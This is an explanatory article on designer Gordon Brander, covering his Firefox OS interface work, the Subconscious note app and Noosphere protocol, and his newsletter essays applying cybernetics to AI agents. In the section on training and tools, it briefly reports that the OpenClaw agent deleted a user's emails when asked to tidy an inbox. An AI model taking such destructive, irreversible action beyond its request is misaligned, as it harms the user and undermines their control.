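# Gordon Brander: browser design, Subconscious, the Squishy Computer newsletter and AI tools

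## Design work on browsers at Mozilla and Google

Gordon Brander is a software designer and engineer. He worked on web browsers at Mozilla and Google, co-founded the note-taking company Subconscious, and since 2025 has built tools for AI agents, which are language models that use tools in a loop so they can act, see the result and act again. He has written about each of these fields while building in it. He describes the subject of his newsletter, *Squishy Computer*, as "Learning to build living software", and in April 2026 he was asking there how several AI agents should cooperate.

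A few terms come up throughout his work. A browser engine is the part of a browser that turns a web page's code into what appears on the screen; the address bar, tabs and buttons around the page are separate software. A protocol is a shared set of rules that lets separately built programs exchange data, such as those used for email and the web. A tool for thought is software meant to help people develop ideas, not just store or format them.

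There is little public record of Brander's jobs before Subconscious. Fission's *EP05 Subconscious Building a Second Brain* lists Google Chrome, Mozilla's Servo, Firefox OS and "metaverse projects at Google Daydream", without job titles or dates. It is the page for a podcast interview with Brander and his co-founder Chris Joel by Boris Mann, chief executive of the software company Fission. In a short note on Brander at BMann Consulting, Mann credits him with work on five browsers but does not name them. Both sources come from Mann's circle, so neither does much to corroborate the other. Firefox OS is the only project listed for which Mozilla's own documents from the time show what Brander did.

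### Firefox OS

Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser, announced this phone system in July 2011 as Boot to Gecko. Gecko is Firefox's browser engine, and the phone was meant to start directly into it. Ben Francis, who worked on the project as an engineer for five years, tells its history in *The Story of Firefox OS* (2017). Gecko ran on the Linux kernel and some hardware code from Android, without Android's Java layer. Everything the user saw, from the dialler to the camera, was written in HTML, CSS and JavaScript, the languages of ordinary web pages. Mozilla hoped to show that the open web could replace app platforms owned by a single company.

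Even the phone's browser had to be a web page. In Mozilla Hacks' *Building the Firefox browser for Firefox OS* (2014), Francis describes starting with a text box, a "go" button and an iframe, a frame that displays one web page inside another. For security, browsers stop the outer page from reading an inner page that comes from a different site, so his browser could not find out the title of the page it was showing. A colleague, Justin Lebar, added a privileged interface to Gecko that gave the browser a few such facts (the title, the address, whether loading had finished) and accepted commands such as "back" and "reload". As a result, anyone who knew JavaScript, including designers, could build a working version of a new idea for the phone.

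Mozilla asked its designers to avoid anything too surprising in version 1.0, so they produced a grid of app icons much like those on Android and the iPhone. Francis came to think that the team had in effect built two browsers: a browser app for web sites and a window manager for web apps, although no clear line separates a site from an app. The built-in apps also had to work offline and needed permission to make calls and send messages. To meet the deadline, the engineers put each app into a signed package that the phone installed. Such a package has no address on the web, so nobody can link to it, and users had to get it from an app store, which Mozilla had set out to avoid.

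### The Rocketbar and sheets

In March 2013, just after version 1.0, Josh Carpenter, the project's first user experience (UX) designer, put Francis in touch with Brander because the two had similar ideas. In December 2011, Francis had drawn a mockup of a bar that would search the whole device, including apps and their contents, but colleagues had found it too radical for a first release. Brander, whom Francis calls "as much of an engineer as he is a designer", had gone further and written a basic prototype in JavaScript. Brander codenamed the concept Rocketbar. He and Francis met weekly to work on it as a side project with a few interested colleagues.

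The idea soon became part of a larger one. At a summit in London in April 2013, the UX team discussed what was distinctive about the web and settled on "flow", the way people follow links from page to page without noticing when they move from one site to another. Over the following weeks, the team turned this into a redesign of the whole system, codenamed Haida. In June, a small group of designers and engineers met in Paris to build a throwaway prototype and test it with users. Brander was there, and Francis's article includes a photograph of him working with Carpenter.

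Mozilla's *Firefox OS/Haida*, a planning document from April 2014, describes how the Rocketbar was meant to work. From any screen, the user taps or swipes the top edge and types. The bar offers favourites, web addresses and apps, including apps the user has never opened. Choosing an app opens it at once, without installation, because it is a web page.

The Rocketbar had little space. A specification that an engineer cites in Mozilla's bug tracker made it an expanded form of the status bar, the strip at the top of the phone. As the strip expanded, its title grew into the Rocketbar's title and the icons beside it disappeared. The bar was open by default on web pages, where people want to see the address, and folded away in apps. An engineer who built a version for user testing reported in another Mozilla bug entry that a reader had to scroll back up some distance before the bar reopened, so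 that a small thumb movement would not open it by accident.

By spring 2014 another designer, Francis Djabri, was in charge of the Rocketbar's user experience. Mozilla's *Firefox OS/systemsfe/epm*, a schedule for the front-end team, assigns Brander and Casey Yee to a different part of Haida, "App Edge Gestures (Sheets)", with Etienne Segonzac as engineer. This is the clearest official record of Brander's role. A staffing chart from the previous December, Mozilla's *FxOS Team Structure 2014* (2013), is consistent with the schedule but less specific, listing a "Gordon" without a surname among the designers for prototyping and interaction patterns.

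Sheets were meant to solve the two-browsers problem in Haida. Every open app and web page became a sheet in a single row, and a swipe from the left or right edge of the screen brought in the neighbouring one. The user no longer had to return to the home screen to start the next app. Mozilla planned to extend the same gesture to movement inside apps. In its planners' example, someone opens the email app, taps a message, and taps a link in the message, which brings up a web page. One swipe from the left returns to the message and a second returns to the list of messages, so the person doesn't have to think about which program displayed each screen.

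Mozilla's designers tested the work at least twice. The first round showed that people confused two uses of the Rocketbar, finding something they already had and discovering something new. Engineers then finished another prototype on April 23, 2014, and the UX team ran usability sessions on it from April 28 to May 9, testing edge gestures among other features. The schedule marks those sessions as done but lists no findings, so it is unknown how well the gestures worked for users.

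The planners noted that the gesture could conflict with swipes that games and other apps already used near the edge of the screen. Memory was a more serious problem. Firefox OS ran each app and each browser tab as a separate process, and a phone that ran short of memory shut down the ones in the background. A user who swiped back might therefore reach an app that was no longer running, which the system would have to restore without a visible break. Mozilla was meanwhile moving toward weaker hardware. From mid-2013 Li Gong, the new head of mobile devices, championed a $25 smartphone with 128 MB of memory. A gesture for moving among open apps would be of little use on such a phone, which Francis concedes could not really run several apps at once in the usual way.

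Engadget's *Firefox OS getting interface revamp, lots of spit and polish* (2014) described the redesign before it shipped, including a pull-down search that doubled as an app launcher and a plan to remove the install button. Users got part of the redesign when version 2.0 added edge gestures for moving between windows and version 2.1 merged the browser into the system. By version 2.2, the phone companies that sold the devices were asking for features that Android had, and Haida lost priority. Mozilla had put off swipes inside apps and the removal of installation until a third phase, and Francis writes that the vision "was never fully realised".

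The released version of the Rocketbar also had minor flaws. In 2015 padamczyk, a user of the bug tracker, complained in *The RocketBar Search doesn't feel very mobile friendly* that people who tapped the bar to edit a search found a long web address instead of their search terms, and had to delete all of it. The reporter added that other mobile browsers handled this better. The fault was small, but it exposed the difference between searching and going to an address, which the design was supposed to hide.

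Mozilla announced in December 2015 that it would stop making phones with carriers. By then 20 devices had gone on sale in more than 30 countries. The manufacturers never shared sales figures, but Francis guesses about five million units, which is under half a percent of one year's smartphone market. He counts edge gestures among the project's achievements and calls the decision to begin by imitating other phones the project's biggest design mistake. He had argued for the browser-like design from the start, so he is not a neutral judge, but his account of the order of events is specific and suggests a good reason why Haida stalled. By the time the designers got their turn, the system already had an app store, installed packages and partners who wanted a cheaper Android.

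After Firefox OS was discontinued, its code remained in use. Hoizey (2019), in *The Legacy of Firefox OS*, quotes Francis's later finding that it had become the basis of KaiOS, then the third-largest mobile operating system. However, KaiOS phones ran outdated versions of Gecko and got their apps from locked-down stores.

### Servo

Servo is a browser engine that Mozilla Research started from scratch. *Experience Report* (Anderson, Bergstrom and colleagues, 2015) explains that the major browsers' engines were all written in C++, a language that gives programmers complete control over memory. The Servo team wrote theirs in Rust, a newer language whose compiler rejects many of the memory errors that C++ allows. They also wanted to spread the work of displaying a page across several processor cores. According to Servo's design notes, the engine calculates the positions of different parts of a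 page at the same time, and draws on a separate thread so that the page keeps responding during layout.

Servo is still in development, now as a project of Linux Foundation Europe. Willison (2026) reports in *Exploring the new `servo` crate* that in April 2026 the team first released it as a library that programmers can build into their own software. The only browser the project supplies is a small one for testing.

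Fission's one-line credit is the only record of Brander's work on Servo. As a designer, he is more likely to have worked on an interface for Servo than on the engine itself. Mozilla did have an interface project, Browser.html, a research effort to build a desktop browser's controls in HTML, much as Firefox OS had done on the phone. Brander's name appears in neither the project's description nor an article about it by Patryk Adaś, who worked on its design, so any involvement is a guess.

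The article also treats a browser as a tool for thought. Adaś follows a woman looking for a pizza restaurant. Links open in new tabs that have no history of their own, and each time she goes back and picks another restaurant, the browser discards the branch she has left. By his count, she loses more than a third of her route. He proposed extending the tab into a "trail", a row that shows the complete path from the first search to a result. People could keep using tabs as before, and later versions might let them annotate trails, share them or reopen them offline. He took the idea from Vannevar Bush, whose essay *As We May Think* described an imagined machine, the memex, in which researchers would leave trails through a personal library. Mozilla has since retired the project.

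### Google Daydream

Daydream was Google's virtual reality system for Android phones. In Voices of VR's *A Discussion with Google’s Daydream Leads on the Future of Mobile VR*, the interviewer describes it as the next step after Cardboard, Google's minimal viewer, and as more closely integrated with the phone's hardware and software. Google discontinued Daydream in 2019.

Most developers were building separate virtual reality apps for app stores, but some of the people on Daydream wanted virtual reality to work like the web, with places that link to one another. One of them was Carpenter, who had left Mozilla for the Daydream team and spoke about the effort in another Voices of VR interview. Digital Trends' *Google is working to provide virtual reality content on any device* describes how owners of the Daydream View headset could open virtual reality pages through Google's Chrome browser for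 Android, when only three phones supported Daydream.

Brander's "metaverse projects" would fit into this work, and since it ran through Chrome, his two Google credits may refer to overlapping jobs. This is an inference from the people he associated with, and there is no record of his title, dates or designs at Google to confirm it. According to the description of his episode of the podcast *The Orthogonal Bet*, he used scenario planning, which tests a strategy against several plausible futures, at both Mozilla and Google.

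## Subconscious and the Noosphere protocol, to the closure in 2024

On 7 March 2021 Brander announced that he was building "something new". In *The web began as a tool for thought* (2021), the first post of his newsletter, he called the project a knowledge garden and a feedback loop between a person's past and future selves, and said he hoped it would work. It became Subconscious, a note-taking app, and Noosphere, the open protocol for linked notes that the app ran on.

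Brander's co-founder, Chris Joel, became chief technology officer. According to Fission, Joel had worked on performance at the internet company Cloudflare and on web standards for Google Chrome. In *Subconscious Beta*, a Squishy Computer post from the summer of 2023, Brander wrote that the two had begun work on Noosphere about two years earlier and built for a year before raising money. Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, dates the Noosphere code repository to 15 July 2022.

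The company raised its seed round (early outside investment) in 2022. In *Subconscious raises a seed*, a Squishy Computer post published by mid-February 2023, Brander named Blueyard, Betaworks and Protocol Labs among the investors but did not disclose the amount.

*Mathew's notes on Revive conference*, in which Mathew Lowry recorded a talk that Brander gave in August 2022, describes Noosphere as "cofunded by mozilla and ipfs". The mention of IPFS is roughly right, because Protocol Labs created IPFS, the storage network that Noosphere used. But Mozilla may not have been a funder. Lowry's notes are the only source for that claim, and Brander did not name Mozilla as an investor. Brander's list of investors may be incomplete, but Lowry could also have misunderstood a remark about Mozilla, Brander's former employer.

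### Notes that provoke new notes

Brander set out the product idea in Squishy Computer's *Building a Second Subconscious* (2021). He contrasted it with Anki, a flash-card program that helps people memorise facts by showing them the same cards at intervals. Brander's program, which he described as "More tarot than flash cards", would also bring back old notes, but to provoke new ideas. It would capture an idea and later show it in combination with others, and the user would write down any new idea that resulted.

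In Squishy Computer's *Subconscious napkin sketch*, Brander connected the plan to a common model of creative work, in which people first produce many options by brainstorming or recombining what they have, then narrow them down by connecting, editing and discarding. Most note-taking software is better suited to the second phase, since it helps people file and find what they already wrote. He hoped resurfaced notes would help with the first.

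He also wanted the app to be a "convivial" tool, the social critic Ivan Illich's term for shared tools, such as bicycles and libraries, that expand people's creative freedom. For Brander this meant that users should own their data, think with others, and be able to adapt the software to their own way of working, and that no single company should own the infrastructure. He thought the early web had offered much of this but lost part of it as it became a platform for apps.

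AI was part of the plan before ChatGPT came out. In *Imagine a notebook*, published in Squishy Computer in October 2022, Brander described an encrypted notebook that would last a lifetime and be inhabited by "little AI spirits who think with you". Some would find related notes, and others would put unrelated notes side by side or write prompts to get the user past a block. They would also bring in new ideas from outside the notebook. People could follow one another's notebooks and build shared ones, such as a fan wiki, a laboratory notebook or the history of a Dungeons & Dragons campaign.

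### The case for a protocol

Brander chose not to build this as an ordinary app with a company server. In his August 2022 talk, he argued that such apps had kept the internet from becoming a useful tool for thinking together. He said that "apps trap thoughts" and blamed the browser's same-origin rule.

An origin is, roughly, one web site. The same-origin policy had kept Francis's phone browser from reading the pages it displayed. Without it, a malicious page in one tab could read a bank statement in another. But the policy also keeps each web app's data separate, so a note in one app cannot easily use a note in another, even when both belong to the same person.

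Others have made similar complaints. *Towards a local-first, trustworthy Web*, an essay on Robin Berjon's website, argues that the rule gives browsers a natural boundary to work with but makes it hard to combine two services safely, since new threats appear once two origins can communicate. According to Techdirt's *How One 1990s Browser Decision Created Big Tech's Data Monopolies*, Alex Komoroske, a former executive at Google and Stripe, traced the rule to a quick fix that the browser company Netscape made one night in the 1990s.

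The same-origin rule can only be part of the explanation, because it applies to web pages, and phone apps that never run in a browser also make notes hard to move. A company that stores its users' notes has commercial reasons to make leaving difficult. But Brander's remedy does not depend on the rule being the main cause. If notes are stored in a shared format outside any one app, several apps can read them, and a user who dislikes one can switch to another.

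He called this ability to leave "credible exit". Squishy Computer's *Noosphere design principles* lists three things people should be able to take with them when they leave: their data, their identity, and their network of contacts. An export button usually covers only the data.

### How Noosphere worked

Noosphere relied on content addressing, which means finding a piece of data by its hash, a short string of characters computed from its contents. The same data always produces the same hash, and any change produces a different one. A computer can therefore accept data from a stranger and recompute the hash to check that nobody has altered it. IPFS is a peer-to-peer network that stores and fetches data this way, and its hashes are called content identifiers, or CIDs.

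Brander and Joel described the protocol's main parts in Squishy Computer's *Noosphere, a protocol for thought*. The protocol wrapped each note in a memo, whose headers included the file type, the CID of the note's text, and the CID of the memo's previous version. A program could recover the note's whole history by following the CIDs from each version to the one before it. A memo could hold any kind of file, so other developers could use the protocol for things besides notes.

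A CID identifies one fixed version, so it is a poor address for a note that someone keeps editing. Noosphere dealt with this through the sphere, one user's collection of notes. *Noosphere*, Joel's page about his work at the company, lists the sphere's contents. The sphere matched each note's path, for example /cat-thoughts, with the CID of its latest memo. It also held an address book, which matched the user's nicknames for other people ("petnames") with their public keys, and a record of who had permission to change the sphere.

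The user controlled the sphere with a pair of cryptographic keys. The user keeps the private key secret and signs with it, and anyone with the public key can check the signatures. Permissions followed UCAN, a scheme created by Fission's co-founder Brooklyn Zelenka. According to Fission's *projects we love subconscious*, users could delegate permissions and later revoke them without handing over their own key. A second device could have its own key pair and permission to write to the sphere. Joel was the main author of UCAN's Rust implementation.

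With these parts, people could link to each other's notes without a central register of names. A link such as @bob/cat-thoughts meant "the note at this path in the sphere of the person I call Bob". Someone else could use the name Bob for a different person, because each reader's address book determined whose key it stood for. Joel also designed a way to chain address books so that the web's domain names could also supply names, but the team never fully implemented it.

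Running a full peer-to-peer node drains a phone's battery, so Noosphere gave each user a sphere server, a cloud computer that stayed online and handled networking. It kept copies of the user's notes and those of the people they followed, looked up names, and exchanged updates with other sphere servers. Brander and Joel called them "basically boring web2 servers with a little IPFS sprinkled on top".

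### From Alice's phone to Bob's

Suppose Alice writes a note about compost and publishes it, and that Bob already follows her.

1. Alice's app computes the hash of her text and puts the resulting CID in a new memo. If she has edited an older note, the memo also refers to the previous version.
2. The app updates her sphere so that /compost points to the new memo. This changes the sphere, so the sphere gets a new CID too. The app signs it with a key that has permission to do so.
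3. Her phone sends the changes to her sphere server, which stores copies and makes them available over IPFS. The server also publishes a signed record to a distributed hash table, a lookup table that many computers maintain together. Anyone who looks up Alice's public key there finds the CID of her latest sphere.
4. Bob taps a link to @alice/compost. His sphere server finds "alice" in his address book, gets her public key, and uses it to look up the record.
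5. The software checks Alice's signature and fetches her sphere. There it finds the CID for /compost, with which it fetches the memo and then the text. The hashes confirm that Bob has received what Alice published.

If the company's server vanished, Alice would still have her notes and key on her phone. Bob's app also kept copies of what he followed, so he could still read the compost note offline. New edits would stop reaching him until Alice found another sphere server, which anyone could set up because the code was open source. Bob would not have to change anything when she switched, because his address book contained her key rather than a server's address.

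The weak point is that a CID doesn't guarantee that the data still exists. Some computer has to keep a copy, and for most users that would have been one of the company's computers. Noosphere allowed others to replace the company, but somebody still had to volunteer to run the replacement. Joel notes that the protocol could use any content-addressed storage, not just IPFS.

### The beta

Subconscious Beta had soft-launched by mid-August 2023 as a private test on the iPhone. Each tester had a sphere secured by their own key, and the app worked offline. Testers could publish notes, follow people, link to notes in other spheres and move between spheres. Below each note, the app showed related notes from the tester's own sphere and the spheres they followed. This was the beta's closest feature to the oracle of 2021. Brander's feature list included no AI helpers.

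Noosphere supported only public data at this stage. Private drafts stayed on the device, so testers could not sync a private note or share it with one friend. End-to-end encrypted notes, which only chosen readers can open, were first on the list of planned additions. *Imagine a notebook* had opened with the image of an encrypted notebook less than a year earlier.

The beta also had no feed of updates from the people a user followed and no way to search for new people. Brander called the editor "pretty basic". The company temporarily ran its Noosphere servers in isolation from most of IPFS to learn how to scale them, so during the test the copies on people's phones were the main protection if the company disappeared.

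Brander gave no user numbers, either when he launched the beta or when he closed the company.

### The closure

Brander announced on 16 May 2024 that the company was shutting down. He wrote in the Squishy Computer post *Subconscious is winding down* that the team had run into "difficult technical headwinds", had missed its moment in the market and had not found enough people who wanted what it had built.

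Brander thought Subconscious had missed its moment. The original pitch was to combine Twitter with Roam, a program for linking notes. He had expected social networks to move towards open protocols, and Elon Musk's takeover of Twitter in 2022 sped this up. Brander pointed to the growth of Bluesky and Farcaster, two new networks built on open protocols, and to Meta's Threads adopting ActivityPub, the protocol behind Mastodon. By early 2024 these competitors had found an audience, while Subconscious was still struggling with what he called "protocol integration challenges", which he did not specify.

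He also concluded that he had been building the wrong thing. He argued that people used note-taking tools to think better, and that after ChatGPT they could use an AI model for that. He wondered whether software might generate notes on demand, and whether people needed notes at all. In 2022 he had imagined AI helpers inside the notebook, but by 2024 he suspected that they could work without one. Personal AI now seemed the better project, but he thought the company was not set up for it and had too little money left.

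The timing explanation fits the known dates well. Subconscious opened its beta in the summer when many people were looking for an alternative to Twitter, but it let testers in slowly and had no feed. The AI explanation is harder to check, since Brander did not report that testers had left for chatbots. It also applies to only half of the pitch, because by his own account open social networks were finding users more than a year after ChatGPT appeared.

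Testers could export their notes as plain text files before the app expired, but there was no other Noosphere app to which they could move their identity and contacts. The last change to the code repository dates from 8 July 2024, and its owners have since archived it. Mann wrote at BMann Consulting (2024) on the day of the announcement that Fission, which had supplied the permission scheme, had also just closed.

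### Brander's verdict on decentralised designs

In April 2026, in Squishy Computer's *Dropping to log-level*, Brander looked back on about five years of exploring decentralised software. He separated the ideas that work, "user-owned keys and hash addressed data", from those that only seem as if they should. His example of a dead end was the flat peer-to-peer network, in which every participant's computer has the same role.

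He had given his reasons in October 2024, in Squishy Computer's *Nature's many attempts to evolve a Nostr*. Ordinary computers make unreliable peers because when someone closes a laptop, that peer disappears, and others waste time trying to reach it. Requests may have to pass through several machines, each with limited bandwidth. Without a central copy of the data, peers can hold conflicting versions that the software has to merge.

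As a result, Brander argued, a growing network comes to depend on a few machines that are fast and always on. He cited Gnutella, a file-sharing network that ran into trouble when it reached tens of thousands of users, and whose designers turned to "supernodes" as it grew to millions. Reliable machines attract more connections and so become even more central. By then, the engineers have done the hard work of supporting a network of equals "that will never exist in the end".

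He did not think federation was the answer either. In a federated system such as email, users choose a server and the servers talk to each other. If each of n servers must contact all the others, they need n(n − 1) connections, or 90 for ten servers and 9,900 for a hundred. Brander calls this growth exponential, but it is quadratic. Large hubs take over the traffic, and they still hold the users' accounts and keys.

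Brander preferred the design of Nostr, a protocol for social networking. Users sign messages with their own keys and post them to a few servers, called relays, which do not need to communicate with each other. Readers fetch messages from the relays and check the signatures. If a relay shuts down or bans someone, that person keeps their identity and already has copies of their messages on other relays. He reasoned that big servers would emerge anyway, so it was better to plan for them and make sure they didn't own the keys.

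This was only partly a reversal. Noosphere's design principles already included the statement that centralisation "emerges organically in all evolving systems", and its sphere servers were effectively supernodes. Nostr leaves out the peer-to-peer layer through which Noosphere's servers found and exchanged data. Brander's examples show that hubs are common and useful, but they don't establish his general claim that every network must form them.

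Freenet's developers, who are building a peer-to-peer platform for apps, are still pursuing the design he rejects. In a May 2026 *Show HN* post on the programmers' forum Hacker News, they addressed one of his objections, though they were not replying to him. Every Freenet app must define a rule for merging different versions of its data, and the rule must give the same result regardless of the order in which they arrive. Peers that receive updates at different times can then end up with the same data without a central server. The network had been running since December, and its first apps included a group chat and a publishing system.

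But a merge rule doesn't keep laptops switched on, and Brander's prediction is about large networks. It would be wrong if Freenet grew to millions of users without coming to depend on a small class of powerful machines. Some peer-to-peer developers also object on political grounds that dependence on big data centres lets their owners impose terms on everyone else. Brander answers that a relay has little power over people who hold their own keys and can leave, but this is true only as long as other relays accept them.

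## The Squishy Computer newsletter and its arguments about AI agents

For its first three years, Brander's newsletter shared the name of his company, Subconscious. On 15 June 2024, a month after announcing the company's closure, Brander renamed the newsletter Squishy Computer and relaunched it as a lab notebook on AI, tools for thought, decentralised protocols and "malleable computing", meaning software that people can reshape for themselves.

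Brander wants to know how to make more software that is "organic, open-ended, and evolving", as he thinks the internet and the web are. He compares this work to gardening, a comparison he took from the musician Brian Eno, who sets up a piece of music and waits to hear how it develops. Brander thinks innovation happens when a system produces something unexpected. He argues that a system planned from the top down can't do this because its planners already know everything it will produce. But planners rarely know that much. Mozilla planned Firefox OS in detail, and its code still ended up in KaiOS phones, which weren't part of the plan.

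Most of Brander's theory comes from cybernetics, the study of how animals, machines and organisations regulate themselves through feedback. He was already using it when he designed Subconscious. In an early post quoted on the page *Gordon Brander*, he suggests that people build "a cybernetic system" instead of fighting a broken one "through force of will".

It is unclear what paid work Brander did in the year after the closure. In June 2024 he wrote only that he was going to build something new. The newsletter's archive lists nine posts by him from August 2024 to June 2025, followed by a four-month gap. By October 2025 he had spent a couple of months on Deep Future, an AI agent for scenario planning.

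The first of the nine, *Raw intuitions about startups*, explains the company's failure more specifically than the closing announcement did. Brander reasoned that a young company can take one big risk, which he called an "innovation token", and that Subconscious had taken two by combining a new technology with a new kind of product. It could have built a Roam-like program on its protocol. Obsidian, another note-taking program, found a market with that kind of product in the same years, though he doubted that the opportunity was big enough for venture capital. Alternatively, Subconscious could have given up the protocol and built something new on ordinary web technology. He suspected that neither would have been enough, because AI was about to upset the whole category.

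He also distinguished problems that need the right expert from those that need many parties with different interests to cooperate, an idea he credits to Berni Seefeld. Brander thought the hardest part of a decentralised protocol was of the second kind, since a new protocol starts without the web's thirty years of tools and habits.

### Goals from feedback

In *Pond brains and GPT-4*, Brander begins his account of AI with the cyberneticians Stafford Beer and Gordon Pask, who tried to build computers out of living things. Beer attempted to get water fleas to swallow iron filings so that he could influence them with magnets. He also tried single-celled organisms that respond to light, and finally a whole pond. A pond adapts to unforeseen changes, although nothing in it represents the situation in words or symbols. Beer concluded that in this practical sense ecosystems can solve problems that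 people can't.

The essay takes its definition of the brain from W. Ross Ashby, another cybernetician, who called it an "acting machine" that gets information and does something about it. By that standard, ant colonies and thermostats are intelligent too. Brander argues that goal-seeking needs only feedback, a loop in which the results of earlier actions affect later ones. He uses this to answer the complaint that a language model is "just predicting the next token" (a word or part of one), since one could equally object that an ant colony is just following scent trails.

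A language model works in a loop, adding each token it produces to the text from which it predicts the next. An agent has a second loop through its tools. In 2026 Brander credited this second loop with making models much smarter, and linked to his earlier post, *Feedback is all you need*.

But the definition is very broad. *re smtm negative feedback on negative feedback*, a LessWrong post responding to someone else's essay, complains that people with one grand theory of the brain "have a hammer and everything looks like a nail". The same criticism applies to Brander. Ponds, thermostats and language models all contain loops, but knowing this tells us little about what any of them can do.

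Feedback also doesn't explain where a goal comes from. It can keep a room at 20 degrees, but a person chose that temperature. In *POSIWID* (30 April 2026), Brander uses evolution to explain the goals of systems when nobody sets them. The title abbreviates Beer's slogan "the purpose of a system is what it does". Beer meant that people should judge a system by its behaviour, not its makers' intentions, and that it is pointless to say its purpose is something it constantly fails to do.

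Brander argues that a system people design becomes an evolved system once it has to compete, and that the purpose of an evolved system is to survive and propagate. His example is wheat, whose purpose is to make more wheat. Grain for the farmer is a by-product, and a farmer who forgets this may kill the crop. Brander then decides that "purpose" isn't quite the right word. He says instead that some things continue because they do what allows them to continue, and admits that this is a tautology.

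Taken literally, Beer's slogan implies that a system can never fail at its purpose. Subconscious found too few users and closed, but nobody would call that its purpose. Beer's word "constantly" weakens this objection a little, because it limits the slogan to systems that fail for years while people keep them running. The slogan also gives no way to choose which of the many things a system does is its purpose. A bus network, for example, carries passengers, burns fuel and employs drivers. Brander accepts this point and concludes that nothing has a single purpose. He dislikes it when people use the slogan as an accusation, because that reduces a complicated system to a verdict of good or bad.

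His claim about survival is weaker. For competition to make a system evolve, something must also copy the system with variations, so that the more successful versions become more common. Wheat is also an awkward example. Domesticated wheat has largely lost the ability to scatter its own seed, and it survives because farmers want grain and sow it again. The farmer's purpose, which Brander treats as incidental, is a large part of the selection pressure.

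### Ashby's law and the creative use of ambiguity

In cybernetics, a system's variety is the number of different states it can be in. Ashby's law of requisite variety concerns a controller that must keep a system within acceptable limits. *Ashby's Law of Requisite Variety* gives it as an inequality:

|E| ≥ |D| / |R|

Here |D| is the number of disturbances that can affect the system, |R| the number of responses the controller has, and |E| the number of acceptable outcomes. With 1,000 disturbances and one acceptable outcome, the controller needs at least 1,000 responses. If ten outcomes are acceptable, 100 responses may be enough.

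The result depends on the assumption that two different disturbances lead to different outcomes when the controller gives the same response to both. A roof breaks this assumption because it keeps out many kinds of rain with a single response.

*W. Ross Ashby, 1903–1972* calls the law "a very simple theorem of information theory". In *Requisite Variety and Its Implications for the Control of Complex Systems*, Ashby (1958) connected it to Claude Shannon's theorem about how much error a correction channel can remove from a message. A correction channel carries extra information about mistakes.

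Brander applied the law to programming in *Specify it only somewhat* (25 January 2026). A programmer can usually control ordinary code, because the same script produces the same instructions every time. A coding agent may write a different program each time it is given the same English request, so the programmer has less control. Brander asks whether that could be an advantage.

Brander takes his models from music. For *Music for Airports*, Eno played several tape loops of different lengths at once, so that the combinations kept changing. Loops of 20 and 21 seconds, for instance, would line up again only after seven minutes. In Terry Riley's *In C*, every performer plays the same 53 short patterns in the same order but decides how often to repeat each one before moving on, so no two performances are alike and none is the correct one. Brander suggests that people could direct agents in this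 way, or as players direct the computer game *Dwarf Fortress*, in which they assign general tasks but do not control individual dwarves.

Ashby's inequality helps show when this is good advice. Riley could leave a lot open because he was happy with a huge number of outcomes. A payroll program has one right answer for each employee, so ambiguity about the calculation only causes errors, although the designer might welcome several versions of the screen. Riley did fix the notes and their order. An agent's user could similarly fix the tests that a program must pass and leave the rest open.

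### Folding context

A month later, in *Folding context* (25 February 2026), Brander described a way to get varied ideas from a model and then combine them. It relies on the context window, the text that a model can take into account at one time. He works in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and follows these steps:

1. He finds three papers related to a difficult programming problem.
2. He opens three separate sessions of Claude and has each read one paper.
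3. He questions each session about its paper, saves a summary of each conversation to a file and clears the context.
4. He has Claude read the three summaries and write a synthesis with a table of comparisons.
5. He saves the synthesis, clears the context again, and starts a new conversation that includes only the synthesis.

He studies philosophers the same way, using encyclopedia pages on Plato, Kant and Nietzsche instead of the papers. His team has begun storing the summaries alongside its code so that they are available in later sessions.

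Brander says the results are "much, much better" than without folding. He thinks this is because his questions draw out the parts of each paper that matter for his problem, and the summaries compress them. Separate sessions can also reach conflicting conclusions, which he values. The procedure follows the same two-phase model of creative work as his plan for Subconscious. He now calls Claude Code "an excellent tool for thought".

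The explanation is plausible, but he reports no comparison. He could give a single session all three papers and the same questions, then have someone judge both sets of answers without knowing which method produced them. Folding can also lose an important condition if a summary leaves it out, and the last session can't detect the omission because it never receives the paper.

In the same post, Brander concludes from Ashby's law that to solve a problem, a language model "has to be at least as large as the problem". The law doesn't support this, because it concerns the number of different responses a system can make, and a small program can make many. For example, ten names can arrive in 3,628,800 different orders, and a program that sorts them must be able to make a different rearrangement for each, yet it can be a few lines long.

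The size of a problem also depends on what the controller is trying to do. Berrisford, in *Ashby's law of requisite variety*, uses the example of a thermostat with a scale from 0 to 100 degrees Celsius. Changing the scale to Fahrenheit would add numbers but no states that matter, since the thermostat can only switch the heater on or off. The law sets only a minimum for success, because a controller with enough responses still has to choose the right one.

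### Training, tools and surprise

Brander also uses variety to explain why chatbots can be dull. A base model, trained only to predict text, produces a far wider range of writing than people normally would, much of it disturbing. Developers then apply reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which makes the kinds of answers people rate highly more likely. Brander thinks this removes almost too much variety, so models tend to "seek toward oatmeal", by which he means bland sameness.

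In his view, tools bring some of the variety back. The results of commands and searches enter the context window and draw out behaviour the model would not otherwise show. His extreme example is OpenClaw, an agent that can have full access to its user's computer. Its creator discovered that it could work out voice transcription by itself. When another user asked it to tidy an inbox, it deleted the emails.

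Carrigan (2024) seems to argue the opposite, that chatbots are "machines to amplify variety" because they reliably add something new to whatever a user gives them. Both may be right, since a chatbot can give one person ideas that are new to them while giving a million people much the same ideas. Brander is concerned about the second effect. Neither he nor Carrigan measures anything, but in principle it is simple to compare a base model with its RLHF version by asking each the same question many times and counting the different answers.

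The claim about tools needs a separate test. An agent that reads a hundred different inboxes will do a hundred different things, even if its response to each inbox is completely predictable. The new information in each inbox is enough to explain those differences, so they don't show that tools restore the variety that training removed. To show that, someone would have to give a model the same tool results many times and find that its answers varied more than they did without tools.

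Brander recognises that some surprises are bad. He quotes the design theorist Ranulph Glanville on the benefits of giving up control, and asks whether he should give up more himself. He was also using his program Busytown to test whether agents in different roles would add variety. Ashby's law supports adding variety, but it also implies that an agent with more variety is harder for its user to control, and the owner of the inbox presumably wanted control.

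### Agents as actors

A single agent can surprise its user, so a group of agents needs rules. In *Agents are actors* (20 April 2026), Brander proposes taking these rules from the actor model, a design for programs that do many things at once. An actor receives messages, updates its private state, sends messages and may create other actors. An AI agent similarly receives a request, updates its context, replies and may start other agents. Brander also compares actors to living cells, which keep their contents behind a membrane and exchange signals through it.

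He borrows four rules:

- Actors never share state, so one can learn something from another only through a message.
- Each actor handles its messages one at a time.
- Sending is asynchronous, so the sender does not have to stop and wait for a reply.
- Sending a message works the same way whether the recipient runs on the same computer or a distant one.

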